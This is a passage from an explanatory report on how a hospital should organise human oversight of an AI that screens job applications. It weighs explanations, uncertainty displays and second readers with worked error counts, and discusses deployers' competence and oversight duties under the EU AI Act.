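The hospital also has to decide what to show beside each of the AI's verdicts. At MIT Solve, written reasons made both experts and non-experts more likely to follow the AI's rejections on subjective grounds, and apparently less likely to overturn mistaken ones. Withholding such reasons has little downside, except that a screener who wants to check a verdict doesn't know where to start.

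It may be better to show her only reasons that she can check quickly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people never followed the AI when an explanation made its mistake obvious, but over-relied on it more when explanations were written. This analysis was exploratory, and the result may not hold with more participants. It supports the hospital displaying "no licence number found" beside the relevant page of the application, but not a paragraph on why a candidate lacks commitment.

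The evidence that showing the AI's uncertainty improves decisions is weak. In one version of the meals experiment, the AI displayed its confidence whenever it was unsure, and participants did no better than with the explanation alone. Those participants were lay people, but professionals don't necessarily use such information well either. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made worse decisions when the AI's prediction was uncertain.

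The hospital can instead use the AI's uncertainty to decide who reads an application. It would send uncertain cases to the nurses, much as MIT Solve's live tool sent them to staff, and hide the AI's verdict. This works only if the AI is wrong more often when it is uncertain, which the hospital can check against the agreed answers. Withholding some verdicts could also make the nurses more receptive to the others, since in the finance experiment an AI that sometimes gave no advice was more persuasive to self-rated experts.

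The other safeguard is a second reader who hasn't seen the AI's verdict. None of the experiments described so far tested this on experts or novices, so its benefit can only be calculated, and it depends on which disagreements the second reader reviews. Suppose the novices judge the 660 conventional applications first, and a nurse reads every case where their first answer differs from the AI's. If everyone's errors are independent, she will read 277 applications, which takes 23 hours, and the hospital will still make 82 mistakes, compared with 86 without her.

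The nurse spends much less time if the novices see the AI's verdict and send her only their overrides. Of about 40 overrides, 30 reject right verdicts and 10 reject wrong ones. If she decides 80 per cent of them correctly, mistakes fall from 86 to 64, and the checking takes her a little over three hours. With the nurses also reading the unusual applications alone, the hospital makes 108 wrong decisions in total, almost the same as if the AI had decided the conventional applications by itself. In this example, the novices and the nurse who checks them together add very little accuracy.

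Hiding the AI's verdict from the nurse makes no difference here, because the AI is right on 75 per cent of the cases that the novices override. At that accuracy, seeing the verdict neither helps nor hurts the nurses. Hiding it would help if the novices became more selective about which verdicts they followed. If writing reasons lowered the rate at which they follow wrong verdicts by 24 percentage points, they would override 55 cases, and the AI would be right on only 54 per cent of them. A nurse who read those cases without the verdict would make about 11 mistakes, compared with 16 if she saw it, and the hospital's total would fall to 95 mistakes.

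Checking overrides doesn't catch the wrong verdicts that novices accept, of which there are 56 in the original example. To recover some of the wrongly rejected applicants, the hospital could have a nurse read 50 of the rejections on which the novices and the AI agreed, without telling her the decision. If the AI makes as many wrong rejections as wrong passes, about four or five of the 50 will be mistakes. Because the nurse is also wrong a fifth of the time, she will pass about 13 applicants, fewer than four of whom were wrongly rejected. If a second nurse then reads those 13 and the hospital reinstates only the applicants both nurses would pass, it will bring back about five people, three of them correctly.

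### The duty of competence in EU law

Choosing who oversees the AI is also becoming a legal question for employers in the European Union. The EU's AI Act treats certain uses of AI, including uses in hiring, as high-risk. It sets separate duties for the *provider*, who develops the system, and the *deployer*, who uses it (here, the hospital).

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for a group of systems that includes those used in employment, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which could matter to a public hospital.

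The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design and supply high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and "remain aware" of automation bias. It requires two competent people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people biometrically. An employer therefore doesn't need a second reader to comply with the article.

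Article 26(2), which Bluenote Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't define competence, set a test or require a qualification in the field.

The Omnibus weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, partly because the stricter duty burdened smaller firms. Cuatrecasas reports that, under the new article's wording, no individual has to reach a particular level. A short course may therefore help the hospital with Article 4, but it doesn't show that the staff who took it are competent under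 Article 26.

The wording of Article 26 does not bar the hospital from assigning oversight to a novice because of her job title. She is probably competent to oversee the licence check, since she can see a mistake and correct it. The case for having her oversee verdicts on quality is weaker. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to detect when the system goes wrong, but in the hospital's own test novices accepted 85 per cent of the system's mistakes. A novice may be fully aware of automation bias and still not know enough about nursing to see that a verdict is wrong. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act concentrates on providers and deals inadequately with design and context as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard it is to enforce a duty of awareness.

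Another difficulty is that the hospital gets better results when a nurse makes the final decision on every override, but then the novices have no authority to overturn a verdict themselves. The hospital could argue that the nurses are the overseers and the novices only alert them to doubtful cases. The nurses would then oversee about 40 of the 660 conventional verdicts, plus whatever sample of the agreed rejections they read. It is uncertain how a regulator or court would view this.

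An employer could also appoint a novice mainly so that it can say a person was involved. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. The hospital's follow rates would be better evidence of competence than a job title or a training certificate. But they could also count against the hospital if it saw from them that its novices missed most of the AI's mistakes and still left those novices in charge.
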